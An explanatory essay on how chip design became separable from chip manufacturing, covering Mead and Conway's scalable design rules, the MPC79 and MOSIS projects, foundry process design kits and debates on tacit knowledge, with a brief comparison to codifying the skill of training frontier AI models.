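# Chip Design Tools, Foundries and Which AI Training Skills Can Be Written Down

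## Background: how a chip is made, and what it means to write a skill down

Fabless companies, such as Nvidia and AMD, design chips but own no factory, or "fab". Foundries manufacture chips designed by other companies, and the largest is the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). A few integrated manufacturers, such as Intel, do both. In the mid-1970s nearly every chip company was integrated, and its designers could ask the people who ran the fab questions in person. Between the late 1970s and the 1990s, engineers put much of the skill of designing a chip into rules, software and data files, so design teams no longer needed their own factory. The skill of manufacturing the most advanced chips did not spread this way, and very few firms have it today.

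One possible explanation is that people can write down how to design a chip but not how to make one. Whether that is right depends on what designing and making a chip involve, and on what it means to write a skill down.

### From circuit to chip

A chip is a small piece of silicon that carries a circuit of transistors connected by wires. A transistor is an electrically controlled switch. One chip has anywhere from tens of thousands to billions of them, according to KLA, which makes inspection equipment for chip factories.

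*How a chip is designed*, an introduction for outsiders, lists early planning choices such as the number of processor cores, the power limit and the clock speed. The engineers then describe the circuit in a hardware description language such as Verilog or VHDL, which looks much like a programming language. Electronic design automation (EDA) software translates the description into a network of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each perform one simple operation, then places the cells and routes the wires between them. The result is a layout, a drawing of shapes on many layers. Designers check that the layout does what the description requires and that it obeys the manufacturer's design rules, which are geometric limits such as the minimum width of a wire. Then they send the files to the manufacturer, a step called tape-out.

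The manufacturer turns the layout into masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one exposure. Production starts with a wafer, a polished slice of very pure silicon. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, by ASML, the Dutch company that builds the most advanced lithography machines, describes what follows. The manufacturer lays a thin film of material over the wafer and coats it with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light strikes it. A lithography machine projects the pattern of a mask onto the resist. Etching then removes material where no resist protects it, and the manufacturer drives ions into the silicon to change how it conducts. This cycle repeats many times to build up the chip layer by layer.

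The number of steps depends on the process and on what counts as a step. Older processes need hundreds. AnandTech's *TSMC Roadmap Update* expected well over 1,000 for TSMC's 3 nm process, and KLA speaks of thousands, spread over potentially hundreds of machines. (A name like "3 nm" labels a generation of manufacturing technology, or process node, and no longer measures any particular part of the chip.) TechRadar's *The future of leading-edge chips according to TSMC* reports 81 masks for the older 5 nm node. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis puts production time for a 5 nm wafer at about three months, and 3 nm wafers take longer. An engineer who changes an early step may therefore wait weeks to find out whether the finished chips are better.

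At the end, the fab tests the wafer. Small test structures show whether the transistors switch at the intended voltage, and then a tester feeds signals into each chip and checks the response. The share of chips that work is called the yield. A saw cuts the wafer apart, and the good chips go into packages with electrical contacts.

Chip designers and process engineers need very different knowledge. A designer has to know what the chip is for, how to divide the job among blocks of circuitry, and how to find mistakes before tape-out. The designer needs only a summary of the manufacturing process that covers which shapes the fab can print and how fast and power-hungry the resulting transistors will be. Foundries supply this summary as a set of files called the process design kit. Process engineers don't need to know what the chip computes. They have to know how to keep a film even across a wafer,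 how each machine drifts between services, and how to trace a particular pattern of failed chips to the step that caused it.

### Skills that people cannot explain

That last ability, inferring a cause from a pattern of failures, is an example of what scholars call tacit knowledge, which is skill that people use but have not written down or cannot fully write down. Its opposite, codified knowledge, is in a form that others can use without help from the people who wrote it down.

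In *Tacit Knowing*, the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) began with the examples of cycling and swimming. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to say how, and can ride well even if her theory of it is wrong. Polanyi argued that a skilled person attends to the whole performance and only relies on the parts. Attending to the parts spoils the performance, as when a batsman looks at the bat instead of the ball. He found the same structure in intellectual skills. Medical students can learn lists of symptoms from a textbook, but they learn to recognise a disease at the bedside, under a teacher.

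Polanyi thought that tacit skill could be partly analyzed. Motion studies can identify some of the movements that make up a skill, and trainers can use the results. But such studies are always incomplete, because the learner still has to discover how to combine the movements. Any set of instructions is incomplete in the same way, since a pupil who follows it successfully has supplied something the teacher could not put into words.

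*To Know is to Be* (Bartholomaei, 2005), a review of the debate, quotes Polanyi's later, more radical claim that words, formulae, maps and graphs are "strictly meaningless" without the tacit knowledge of the people who use them. This is probably true, and it is a useful warning against thinking that a file of design rules could teach chip design to someone with no background in it. But because the claim applies to every document, it cannot explain why half of the chip industry's skill spread through files while the other half stayed where it was.

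### The laser that nobody could build from the literature

The best-known field evidence is *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), a sociologist's study of how laboratories learned to build a new gas laser, the "transversely excited atmospheric pressure" or TEA laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the laser in early 1970, after keeping it classified for two years. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, interviewed their members, and later visited the five North American laboratories from which the technique had come. The laser was convenient to study because the equipment was cheap, someone with experience could build the simpler version in a few days, and it was easy to tell whether a laser worked.

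Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had brought in people from one. Four of the twelve transfers Collins mapped involved someone moving for a long stay. Respondents also described two failed attempts to learn from a middleman who had all the details but had never built the device. One British group made what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up.

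Some of this was plain secrecy. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article contains "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, knowing the visitors would not think to ask about what mattered.

The rest was ignorance, some of it at the source laboratory. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins recalled that people who worked from a circuit diagram naturally put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead from there to the top electrode was then too long, so its inductance was too high and the laser would not fire. Anyone who had seen a working model built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, whether or not they knew why. The electrodes, by contrast, needed less precision than the source laboratory had implied. It had passed on equations for their shape,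 along with the impression that the machining had to be very exact, which one laboratory found impossible. Another British group had filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

The 1974 paper supports a weaker conclusion than the one people often draw from the laser story, which is that the most important knowledge can never be written down. John Naughton, in a 2023 Guardian column quoted in DevelopSense's *Tacit Knowledge Transfer Makes the News*, applied the story to the difficulty of moving chipmaking from Taiwan to the United States, and described the laser as comprehensively documented. But the early articles on the laser were mostly claims to priority and left out detail on purpose. Once somebody noticed the missing facts, they were easy to state, such as that one lead had to be short and that the electrodes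 were not a concern. Collins later sorted tacit knowledge into three kinds, which Kiesling's *New Work on Tacit Knowledge* lists as somatic, relational and collective, and complained that Polanyi had made the subject seem more mysterious than it is. Most of the laser story seems to involve relational knowledge, which people could explain but have not, because they are keeping a secret or do not realise what the other person lacks.

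Such knowledge can still be slow to transfer. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, reports that Western laboratories took until 1999 to repeat measurements on sapphire that Russian scientists had made some 20 years earlier, and attributes at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge.

### Not worth writing down

If people could write down much of the knowledge that passes for tacit, why don't they? Cowan, David and Foray (2000) gave an economist's answer in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, which they called a sceptic's guide to the subject. Their scheme, as Kimble describes it in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, divides knowledge into what people have already put into words, what they could put into words but have not, and what they cannot express at all. The three economists set the last kind aside as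 "not very interesting" because nobody has a decision to make about it.

Cowan and colleagues were interested in knowledge that people could articulate but have not, or seem not to have. In some groups a manual exists, but the members know it so well that they never open it. A visitor who sees no manual in use wrongly concludes that the skill is tacit. Cowan and colleagues thought that many studies of tacit knowledge had made this mistake. Other groups have no manual, and the question is whether one would be worth the effort. Somebody has to develop the concepts and vocabulary, settle disagreements, write the manual and keep it up to date. Kimble notes that keeping it up to date takes the most work in a new activity whose content has not yet settled. The benefit is greatest where many people need the knowledge or want to combine it with other knowledge. This sort of accounting tends to leave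 out the risk that a firm that writes down what makes it special becomes easier to copy.

Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall replied in 2002 with *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?*, arguing that facts about the world differ from skills and that people can rarely codify a whole body of knowledge without losing something. Kimble gives the example of Xerox, whose early attempts to record its employees' knowledge captured how the company thought the work should be done but missed what the staff actually did, which later turned out to be vital.

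Both sides can be right about chips. A design rule that sets the minimum gap between two wires leaves out nearly everything the process engineers know about why the gap can't be smaller, but designers can work well without that knowledge. What is lost in writing a skill down matters only if the person using the written version needs it, and that varies from job to job.

### Written down, public, usable

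Discussions of who "has" a technology tend to run together three conditions that can occur separately.

Knowledge can be written down and still be secret. A fab keeps a recipe for every manufacturing step, with temperatures, gas flows and times in enough detail for the machines to run from it, but competitors don't get to see these recipes.

Public knowledge about a technology is not always enough to let someone make it. TSMC says on its website that its 2 nm process went into volume production in the last quarter of 2025 and uses nanosheet transistors, in which the gate wraps around thin stacked sheets of silicon. Engineers have also published a good deal about how such transistors work, but a company could not manufacture them just from reading all of this.

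People can also use knowledge they do not have if there is an interface, an agreed set of rules and files that lets two groups work together without knowing each other's methods. For example, chip designers often license their standard cells from other companies, as *How a chip is designed* points out. The designer needs to know a cell's function, size, speed and power consumption, but not how the transistors inside it are arranged. A fabless company uses an entire fab in the same way. The number of firms that can get advanced chips made may therefore grow while the number that can make them shrinks.

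The case comes up in discussions of AI because it is also unclear whether the skill of training large models can be written down. A training run is the computation that produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, from data. The companies that train the most capable models, called frontier labs, employ people who are unusually good at making these runs succeed. If the skill is mostly in those people's heads, a rival who steals a lab's documents is like a physicist trying to build a TEA laser from articles alone, and would do better to hire the staff. If instead the skill gets written into tools that anyone can buy or download, a lead that depends on it will shrink, however carefully the lab guards its files. Someone who steals the weights themselves, however, can run the finished model without knowing how to train one.

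## How simple design rules separated drawing a chip from making it

By the late 1970s, chip manufacturers had already written down their design rules. Conway (2012) recalls in *Reminiscences of the VLSI Revolution* that the rules often filled books of 40 pages or more, and that each new manufacturing process came with its own book. Outsiders could not read these books. Mead (1979) observed in *VLSI and Technological Innovation* that many companies guarded their rules closely even though the rules were very similar.

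Much of the information needed by Carver Mead, a device physics specialist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), and Lynn Conway, a computer architect at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), was already written down. But it was secret, varied from fab to fab, and was too detailed for outsiders to use. Mead and Conway replaced it with two pages that anyone could read.

### Layout inside the integrated manufacturers

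According to Caltech's history of Mead's teaching, engineers drew each layer of a chip by hand on gridded plastic film, then cut the pattern into a second film with a thin red coating and peeled parts of the coating away. A camera shrank the result to make a mask. To save space, layout designers used odd angles and curves wherever the rule book allowed.

This was slow, and it was falling further behind what the fabs could make. Lattin (1979), in *VLSI Design Methodology*, put a layout designer's output at five to ten transistors a day, including checking and corrections. Lattin, who worked at Intel, expected chips of more than 100,000 transistors by 1982. Laying one out would take 60 person-years, and debugging it another 60. He proposed building chips from repeated blocks, which a designer could draw once and copy many times. Intel's 8086 processor had about 29,000 transistor positions,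 of which designers had drawn 6,600 individually. Lattin thought a chip could have ten or twenty transistors for each one drawn, which would cut the 60 person-years of layout to about five.

People outside the manufacturers could rarely get a chip made. Mead was an exception because he consulted for Intel and was a friend of its co-founder Gordon Moore. In 1971 he told a Caltech class that each student would design a circuit, that Intel would make it, and that anyone whose circuit failed would fail the course. Two-thirds of the class had left by the second session. The nine who stayed produced eight circuits, all of which worked. Over the following years Mead noticed that even students with no background in device physics could finish fairly ambitious projects, which suggested that designers might need to know much less about manufacturing than the industry assumed.

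### Switches and lambda

Mead and Conway began working together in 1976, and most of the new method dates from the spring of 1977. They chose a common process called nMOS, which a designer can picture as three levels of wiring. The lowest, diffusion, lies in the silicon itself, the next is polysilicon, and the top is metal. A transistor forms wherever a polysilicon line crosses a diffusion line.

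The designer can treat this crossing as a switch. The voltage on the polysilicon line controls whether current can flow along the diffusion line. A real transistor is more complicated, but its resistance is extremely high when it is off and still much higher than that of the wires when it is on, so the designer can usually ignore the wires' resistance. The polysilicon also holds its charge for a while after the circuit disconnects it, so a switch can store a bit. Mead and Conway added a few rules for combining switches into logic and registers, and a way to estimate speed in multiples of one basic delay. With these, a designer could sketch a circuit in coloured lines, blue for metal, red for polysilicon and green for diffusion, and find a transistor wherever red crossed green.

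The designer still had to turn the sketch into a drawing with real widths and gaps, and the rules for those were in the 40-page books. Conway asked what the simplest set of layout rules would be. Every process has a minimum width for each kind of line, a minimum gap, a minimum overlap and so on. If a designer takes the largest of these minimums and draws nothing smaller, the layout is safe everywhere. Conway called half of that length lambda and wrote the rules as multiples of it. After some adjustment, lines of diffusion and polysilicon had to be at least two lambda wide, and lines of metal at least three.

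For the student chips that Conway's group had made in 1979, lambda was 2.5 microns (thousandths of a millimetre), so a polysilicon line two lambda wide was 5 microns across and a metal line three lambda wide was 7.5. A year earlier, lambda had been 3 microns. When the process improves, only the value of lambda changes, so nobody has to redraw the design. With the change from 3 to 2.5 microns, a block of circuitry 40 lambda square shrinks from 120 microns on a side to 100, taking up about 30% less area.

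The two inventors' accounts of the scalable rules' origin do not quite match. Mead wrote in 1979 that the rules used at Caltech had kept the same form for ten years while lambda fell by more than half. Conway remembers Mead's earlier classroom rules as simplified but still tied to particular processes, and dates the scalable version to 1977.

### Where to cut

Mead thought a manufacturer and an outside designer had to share three things: design rules, a file format, and a standard test chip.

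He argued for dividing the work at the finished layout because that is when one group has to tell the other the least. A designer who hands over a project at the start must also explain the customers, the budget and the skills of the staff. Halfway through, the designer has a block diagram that looks simple but depends on many requirements missing from the specification. Most custom chips of the time changed hands at this stage. Once the layout is complete, the manufacturer needs only the patterns. If the designer hands over masks instead, the two groups have to share more information again, because a mask has to suit the fab's type of photoresist and allow for how much its lines swell or shrink. Mead's group had tried this division on about 30 designs, working with ten fabs and six mask shops.

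The file format was the Caltech Intermediate Form, or CIF, which described the shapes without reference to any particular mask-making machine. With this common format, five design programs and six kinds of mask machine would need 11 translators instead of 30.

### What the simplification cost

Conway calls the first version of the rules "crude and non-optimal". If a fab can print diffusion lines 4 microns wide but needs 5 microns for polysilicon, lambda is 2.5 microns and the designer draws both kinds of line 5 microns wide. Every diffusion line is then a micron wider than it needs to be. The chip comes out larger, and usually slower, than one a layout specialist could have made with the full rule book.

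Mead conceded the loss of density and speed but thought it was bearable. A simpler design reaches the market sooner, and by then lambda may have shrunk. Process engineers can concentrate on one standard process when designers stop asking for variations. He also guessed that tailoring a process and a chip to each other might gain a factor of two, whereas organising the whole system better, with many operations running at once, might gain a factor of a thousand or more. The larger figure was an advocate's hope about future computers, but the argument holds for a much smaller one, as long as designers gain more from rethinking the system than from compacting the layout. Lattin's figure of 60 person-years suggests that compacting the layout had become very laborious.

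The size of the penalty also depends on what a Mead-Conway design is compared with. Many engineers who were not layout specialists built chips from ready-made logic gates. Conway (1982), in *The MPC Adventures*, estimated that this approach made chips worse by a factor of ten or more in a combined measure of area, time and energy. A Mead-Conway design could be small and fast next to those chips.

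The method had other limits. Cadence, a maker of EDA software, describes its timing model as suited to digital design, and many circuits are not digital. The rules also changed over time. Xerox PARC (1985) revised its rules for a newer type of process several times in five months, reducing the minimum size of one kind of contact and adding new limits on current. Simple scalable rules were good enough to let outsiders design chips, but they were not necessarily the best way to draw a commercial one. According to *Design rules*, a guide to layout rules for that newer type of process, designers usually use the micron rules of their target process and accept that they will have to adapt the layout for the next one.

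### Testing the method by making chips

Conway doubted that a few journal articles could launch a method that broke with so much established practice. She proposed a textbook instead, because she thought a thorough book full of examples would look like the product of years of mature practice. Mead at Caltech and Carlo Séquin at Berkeley tried out the first three chapters on students in the autumn of 1977, before the rest were written. Other universities used five chapters the following spring.

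The first course based on the whole draft was Conway's own at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the autumn of 1978. She lectured for seven weeks, then gave the 32 students seven more to design a chip. On 6 December she sent 19 projects to PARC over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Her colleagues there merged them into shared layouts, a firm called Micro Mask made the masks, and a research laboratory at Hewlett-Packard (HP) processed the wafers. The students had their chips by 18 January. One student's design for rotating and mirroring images worked completely. Another student designed an entire microprocessor for the programming language LISP, but it failed because of three small wiring errors.

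The failures also helped the teachers by revealing constraints missing from the rules and topics missing from the book, in time to fix both before the book came out in 1979. Conway concluded that fast fabrication tested the design software, the lectures, the textbook and the method as well as the chips, since a mistake in any of them could lead to a chip that did not work. If chips had taken a year to come back, the students would have left and the book would have been in print by then.

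For this to work, someone has to be able to tell a bad design from a bad wafer. Mead's third shared item, the test chip, was meant to make that possible. The manufacturer would put copies of it on every wafer, and the contract would cover only the test chip. If it measured correctly, the manufacturer had done its job and any remaining fault was the designer's. The industry had not agreed on a standard test chip by January 1981, but Conway's group did measure the electrical properties of its wafers and send the results to the designers.

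In 1979 Conway wanted to find out whether the course would work when neither she nor Mead was teaching it. Collins had asked a similar question about lasers a few years before and found that nobody had built one from written sources alone. Conway also used more than written sources. That summer PARC ran short courses for university teachers, using videotapes of an earlier course. Each teacher went home with several hundred pages of Conway's MIT lecture notes, which she, more than the textbook, considers the first full account of the method. Hon and Séquin's *A Guide to LSI Implementation* (1980) covered the practical side of getting a chip made. In its foreword Conway credited them with turning "Silicon Valley folklore" into a compact body of knowledge.

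She then promised these teachers that if they ran courses, PARC would get their students' designs made within a month of the deadline. The project became known as MPC79, after the "multiproject chips" on which many designs shared one piece of silicon. Mead advised her against the project, partly because he thought each university should deal with the fabs directly, and a senior academic warned the director of PARC that it would embarrass Xerox.

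Twelve universities took part, many of them teaching the course for the first time. When the deadline passed on 4 December 1979, PARC had 82 projects from 124 designers. It shipped the packaged chips on 2 January, 29 days later. Conway's timeline also records a second round in 1980, with 171 projects from 15 organisations, which took 37 to 47 days. In that round, Ron Rivest, a theoretical computer scientist at MIT who had taken the course the autumn before, led the design of a chip for RSA, the encryption method he had co-invented.

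Conway reports that many of the MPC79 chips worked as planned but gives no count, so it is hard to say how good the average student became. Still, unlike the laser laboratories, a class of beginners needed only a short course for their teacher, a book, a set of notes and quick feedback from the fab to design chips. The students did not learn to run a fab, and they did not need to.

| | Usual prototype, about 1980 | MPC79 |
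|---|---|---|
| Cost per design | $15,000 to $20,000 | a few hundred dollars |
| Time to get chips | three to four months, with some luck | 29 days |

Most of the saving in money came from sharing, since all 82 projects fitted on two sets of masks. Two runs at the usual price, divided by 82, come to between about $370 and $490 per project, which is roughly what Conway reported. According to Caltech's history, HP donated the wafer processing, but on these figures the price would have been low even without the gift. The saving in time came more from avoiding queues, because PARC had booked the mask shop and the fab in advance. Its software also collected the designs over the ARPANET and began merging them as soon as the deadline passed.

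### From twelve universities to a public service

About 12 universities taught the course in 1979–80, more than 80 the year after, and 113 by 1982–83. HP and the computer maker DEC started courses for their own engineers.

Conway's explanation is that a new method seems unsound until many people have used it, so a manager in industry who tries one on a large scale risks being blamed. Universities could take that risk. Their students also had a strong reason to follow the common standards, because PARC would make a chip for anyone at the participating universities who sent a CIF file, so, as Conway puts it, everybody used CIF.

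PARC was a research laboratory and did not want to run a national chip service, so in 1980 it passed the system to the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. The institute's version, called MOSIS, opened in early 1981 with money from DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. MOSIS collected designs and combined them. It had no fab of its own, so it bought manufacturing from companies with spare capacity.

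### Public money or idle fabs?

The interface came from universities and a photocopier company, although the chip manufacturers had the most experience. Kuan and West (2020), in *Interfaces, Modularity and Ecosystem Emergence*, argue that this was to be expected, because an open interface lets new competitors in and established firms therefore have little reason to create one. Carmakers, for example, explored modular designs and then went back to integrated ones. The Defense Department, however, wanted chip designs that did not tie it to a single supplier. The Office of Naval Research had supported Mead's work for years, and DARPA paid for the ARPANET and later for MOSIS.

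This argument is convincing about incentives. Intel had a reason to make design easier, as Lattin's figures show, but this gave it no reason to help others design chips. Calma refused to disclose its file format, the industry's leading one, to Caltech.

The part about public money is weaker. Conway's group worked for Xerox, which wanted better chips for the personal computers it was developing, and the wafers came from HP. DARPA had helped fund the work at Caltech, but it launched its large chip design research programme only in early 1980, after MPC79 had succeeded. Its main contribution was to expand and sustain something that already worked. Kuan and West do not claim that DARPA foresaw the outcome, and they point out that DARPA later became the largest funder of SEMATECH, a consortium of integrated manufacturers.

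Commercial pressures also favored separating design from manufacturing. Mead wrote in 1979 that a start-up had been able to equip a fab for one or two million dollars, which venture capitalists would pay, but that an up-to-date one would soon cost tens of millions. Morris Chang, who later founded TSMC, knew many designers who wanted to start their own companies but could not raise the money for a factory. Manufacturers with idle machines were willing to make other people's chips. The first commercial broker between designers and fabs, SynMOS, opened in September 1980, some months before MOSIS, and by the middle of 1982 a trade magazine listed 38 companies offering such services.

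Idle capacity explains why a manufacturer would sell wafers to outsiders, but not why outsiders had a common set of design rules. Each fab could have kept its own rules secret and negotiated every order separately. Other businesses also couldn't rely on idle capacity, because it disappeared whenever the owner's own chips sold well, and some manufacturers wanted rights to the designs they fabricated. The brokers of 1980 and 1982 were building on what MPC79 had shown.

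Kuan and West study a single industry, so they cannot show what would have happened without the government. The rising cost of fabs would probably have separated design from manufacturing eventually. Funding from the government and Xerox most likely made this happen earlier and with design rules that nobody owned.

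## What a process design kit tells designers and what it leaves out

Mead and Conway's rules fitted on two pages partly because students could waste some silicon. Companies that sold chips had to waste less, and they wanted to know how fast a chip would run before paying for masks. TSMC, which opened in 1987 as the first foundry with no chips of its own, had to answer such questions for customers outside its fab.

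Semiconductor Engineering's *The Process Design Kit* describes how these kits began. When a chip had only hundreds of transistors, the company that made it could analyse each one from physical first principles. Foundries instead measured a few standard devices and gave customers a file of the results with the design rules. These were the first process design kits. Foundries added more files as chips became more crowded and effects designers had ignored began to matter.

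### The files and where they come from

A transistor model is a set of equations that gives the current through a transistor for any combination of voltages. To make one, the foundry puts transistors of many lengths and widths on test wafers, measures them at several temperatures, and adjusts the constants in a standard set of equations until the results match the measurements. Because wafers vary, it also supplies versions for unusually fast and unusually slow transistors. The designer runs the models in a circuit simulator, usually a version of SPICE, which calculates the voltages in a circuit in small time steps. A circuit that works with both the fast and the slow versions should work on most of the foundry's wafers.

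To set the design rules, the foundry makes test patterns, such as pairs of wires spaced closer and closer together, and records when the wires start to touch. Designers get the rules as a manual and as a script for software that measures the shapes in the layout and marks every violation. These rules depend on context far more than the lambda rules did. In the generic 130 nm rules in the layout guide *Design rules*, wires on the lowest metal layer normally need a gap of 0.18 microns. They need 0.22 microns if they are at least 0.26 microns wide and run side by side for at least 0.66 microns.

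Some rules guard against damage that can happen only inside the fab. While the fab etches a metal layer with plasma, a large piece of metal can collect electric charge, and if the metal connects to a transistor's gate, the charge can ruin the thin insulation underneath. Antenna rules limit the ratio of the metal's area to the gate's area, which software can check without simulating the plasma. SkyWater, an American foundry, has published the kit for its 130 nm process, and Ansell (2020) added its antenna rules to the public documentation in an update titled *Merge pull request #127 from mithro/more-docs*.

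A layout can obey every design rule and still be the wrong circuit, because somebody left out a wire or joined two that should be separate. The layout-versus-schematic check catches these mistakes by working out the circuit from the shapes and comparing it with the one the designer intended. The check relies on a file from the foundry that lists which overlapping layers form which device, such as polysilicon crossing diffusion to make a transistor. This file needs few measurements, since it follows mostly from the order of the manufacturing steps. A layout-versus-schematic check might have saved the LISP microprocessor from Conway's 1978 course.

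Mead and Conway's students could usually ignore the resistance of the wires. Later chips have thinner wires and many more of them, and the wires' resistance and capacitance (their ability to store charge) slow the signals. Engineers call these unwanted effects parasitics. The foundry measures its metal and insulating layers on test wafers, calculates the capacitance of many arrangements of wires, and puts the results in another file. Software uses this file to add the parasitics to the circuit, and the designer checks the timing again.

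Digital designers rarely simulate single transistors. They work with standard cells, which come from the foundry, a library vendor or their own company, according to SkillSurf's *Introduction to the PDKs*. Library engineers simulate each cell with the transistor models and record its delay in a table, and they may check some entries against real cells on a test chip. The delay depends on how quickly the input changes and how much capacitance the output must drive. If the table gives 40 picoseconds for one load and 60 for a load twice as large, the timing software estimates about 50 for a load halfway between. It then adds up the delays along each path and checks that the signal arrives before the next clock tick. This is so much faster than simulating transistors that designers can check the timing of a whole chip.

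The newest files deal with printing. Once chip features became much smaller than the wavelength of the light that prints them, the pattern on the wafer stopped matching the one on the mask. Manufacturers distort the mask to compensate, but some layouts that pass every other check still print badly. The foundry measures how test patterns print, fits a model of the lithography to the results, and collects shapes known to fail. The designer's software then searches the layout for those shapes. Other entries are only advice. SkyWater's *Periphery Rules* recommends doubling the small vertical connections between layers where there is room, presumably so that one bad connection doesn't ruin the chip.

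### Following one rule out of the fab

*Periphery Rules* also requires a gap of at least 0.270 microns between two areas of diffusion. The fab insulates them by etching a trench into the silicon between them and filling it with oxide. If the trench is too narrow, current can leak underneath it from one area to the other, which engineers call punch-through.

*Criteria & Assumptions*, an unofficial copy of SkyWater's notes on the basis for its rules, gives 0.23 microns as the smallest gap that prevents punch-through. According to the notes, the fab can etch and fill gaps as narrow as 0.15 microns, so punch-through sets the tighter limit. The published rule adds 0.04 microns to that limit, apparently as a safety margin. The notes list a general process tolerance of 0.032 microns at three standard deviations, which should cover about 997 results in 1,000 if the errors follow a bell curve. Adding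 this tolerance to 0.23 gives 0.262 microns, close to the published rule, although the notes contain no formula connecting the numbers.

Lecture slides titled *Design rules* list the same factors, such as how accurately the fab can line up one mask with another, how much its processes vary, and how cautious it has to be to get a good yield. The slides give 30 to 40 mask levels with 5 to 10 steps each, so small risks at each step add up. The margin also differs a lot between rules. For n-wells, the larger regions that hold one of the two types of transistor, the punch-through limit is 0.835 microns and the rule is 1.270. Some of the reasoning is historical. For example, a note beside one spacing for deep wells indicates that somebody took it from another set of rules and rounded it up at a colleague's request.

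The designer can ignore all of this. SkyWater's layouts follow a grid of 0.005 microns, so a gap of 0.265 microns is one step below the 0.27-micron minimum. The software marks the gap, and the mark disappears once the designer moves a shape to widen it.

SkyWater's notes disclose an unusual amount, but far less than a manufacturing recipe would. They give the thickness of several films and the angles of some ion implants, but no etch gases, temperatures or machine settings, and no record of the wafers that failed while engineers were developing the trench. A competitor who read them would learn that 0.27 microns is achievable and roughly what goes wrong below it, but would still have to develop a way of making the trench.

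Foundries can also leave out information for commercial reasons. *Economics of Product Development by Users* (von Hippel, 1998) cites leading users who said that foundries tended to quote the line widths they could be sure of when the process was in an average state of tune, and did not disclose the narrowest lines they could make at their best. Wider lines give higher yields and so lower costs. A customer who needed the true limit had to find out that it existed and then negotiate for it.

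Analog designers reach the limits of the written rules sooner than digital designers because their circuits depend on exact electrical values, not just on whether a switch is on or off. Lyon, who wrote about simplified layout rules in the Mead-Conway style, warned that analog work needs stricter rules and extra statistics, which often come only from a cooperative fab that the designer's company controls. Lyon advised independent digital designers to avoid needing that much detail.

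### Why manufacturers wrote it down

Von Hippel, who studies innovation at MIT, offers an economic explanation for why this knowledge became a product. He calls information "sticky" when it is costly to move to where someone needs it, in a form they can use. Tacit knowledge is sticky, but so is a badly written manual, or a good one whose reader lacks the background. Unlike the skill that Polanyi says can't be specified, stickiness can be reduced by a company that spends money on it.

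Whether writing information down is worth the cost depends on how often it will be used. Suppose that designing a custom chip takes one piece of information from the manufacturer and one from the customer, and that both would cost the same to write down. If the manufacturer has *n* customers who all need the same information about its process, it can use the written version *n* times, while each customer's information is about a single product and would be used only once. It is therefore cheaper to send the manufacturer's knowledge to the customers and let them design the chips. The leading makers of custom chips in the mid-1990s each produced thousands of designs a year, so *n* was large. One workstation designer told von Hippel that a specialist could design the chip equally well only by knowing everything the designer knew about the system.

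The argument probably also helps explain why foundries did not write a similar kit for building fabs. Few companies could use one, and each would be a potential competitor.

Von Hippel's main case is LSI Logic, a custom chip manufacturer. Fairchild, IBM and others had been developing design software for their own staff since the late 1960s. In 1980 and 1981 LSI Logic's founders built a set of design tools and a large library of cells and gave their customers access to them. One of the founders, Wilf Corrigan, described the plan to a senior manager at Fujitsu. The manager called it brilliant but said Fujitsu would not do the same because "if we expose it to outsiders they will steal it". Fujitsu had not even let its American subsidiary have the software.

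LSI Logic's customers could describe a circuit, simulate it and correct their mistakes without ordering a prototype. LSI Logic's software then laid out the chip and returned timing information for another round of simulation. The company therefore took over the design before the layout existed. Mead had warned against handing over a half-finished design, but the simulator removed much of the difficulty because customers handed over a detailed logical description they had already tested.

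The early tools were hard to use, so manufacturers and independent entrepreneurs set up design centres to help. But customers clearly preferred the arrangement, and other manufacturers had to follow. By 1994 LSI Logic had lost its lead, with 7.2% of the market for custom chips to Fujitsu's 9.0%. Von Hippel (2005) adds in *Application*, a chapter on toolkits, that independent software companies later made tools that worked with several manufacturers' processes, so manufacturers that had once sold both design and production skills could be left selling only production.

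The same chapter credits Mead and Conway with the insight behind the gate array, a chip on which the manufacturer has already made the logic gates and the customer decides only how to connect them. This blurs the difference between two methods, because Mead and Conway's students drew their own transistors, while a gate-array customer did not need to know what a transistor looked like.

### Did toolkits cut development time by two-thirds?

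The 2005 chapter reports, without giving data, that toolkits for custom chips cut development time by two-thirds or more for products of equal complexity. The best evidence in von Hippel's work is in the 1998 paper, which reproduces design times published in 1991 and market shares published in 1995.

| Type of custom chip | Work done afresh for each chip | Design time, weeks | Share of sales, 1986 | Share of sales, 1994 |
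|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full custom | every transistor and wire | 52 to 104 | 52% | 20% |
| Standard cell | choosing and connecting ready-made cells | 12 to 52 | 11% | 30% |
| Gate array | connecting ready-made gates | 4 to 26 | 30% | 40% |
| Programmable | setting connections on a finished chip | under 2 | 7% | 10% |

Gate arrays took 75% less time than full-custom chips at the slow end of each range and 92% less at the fast end, which fits the claim. Standard cells saved between 50% and 77%, so the claim holds for only some projects.

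These figures compare different kinds of chip, however, not the same chip designed with and without a toolkit. Engineers kept full-custom design for the most demanding jobs, such as leading-edge memory chips and microprocessors, which would have taken longer anyway. Ready-made cells would also have saved time if the manufacturer's own staff had done all the designing, so the table doesn't show how much time was saved by reusing cells and how much by letting customers do the work. Von Hippel interviewed about 100 experts on custom chips and telephone systems, and says he cannot rule out other explanations for the shift towards design by customers.

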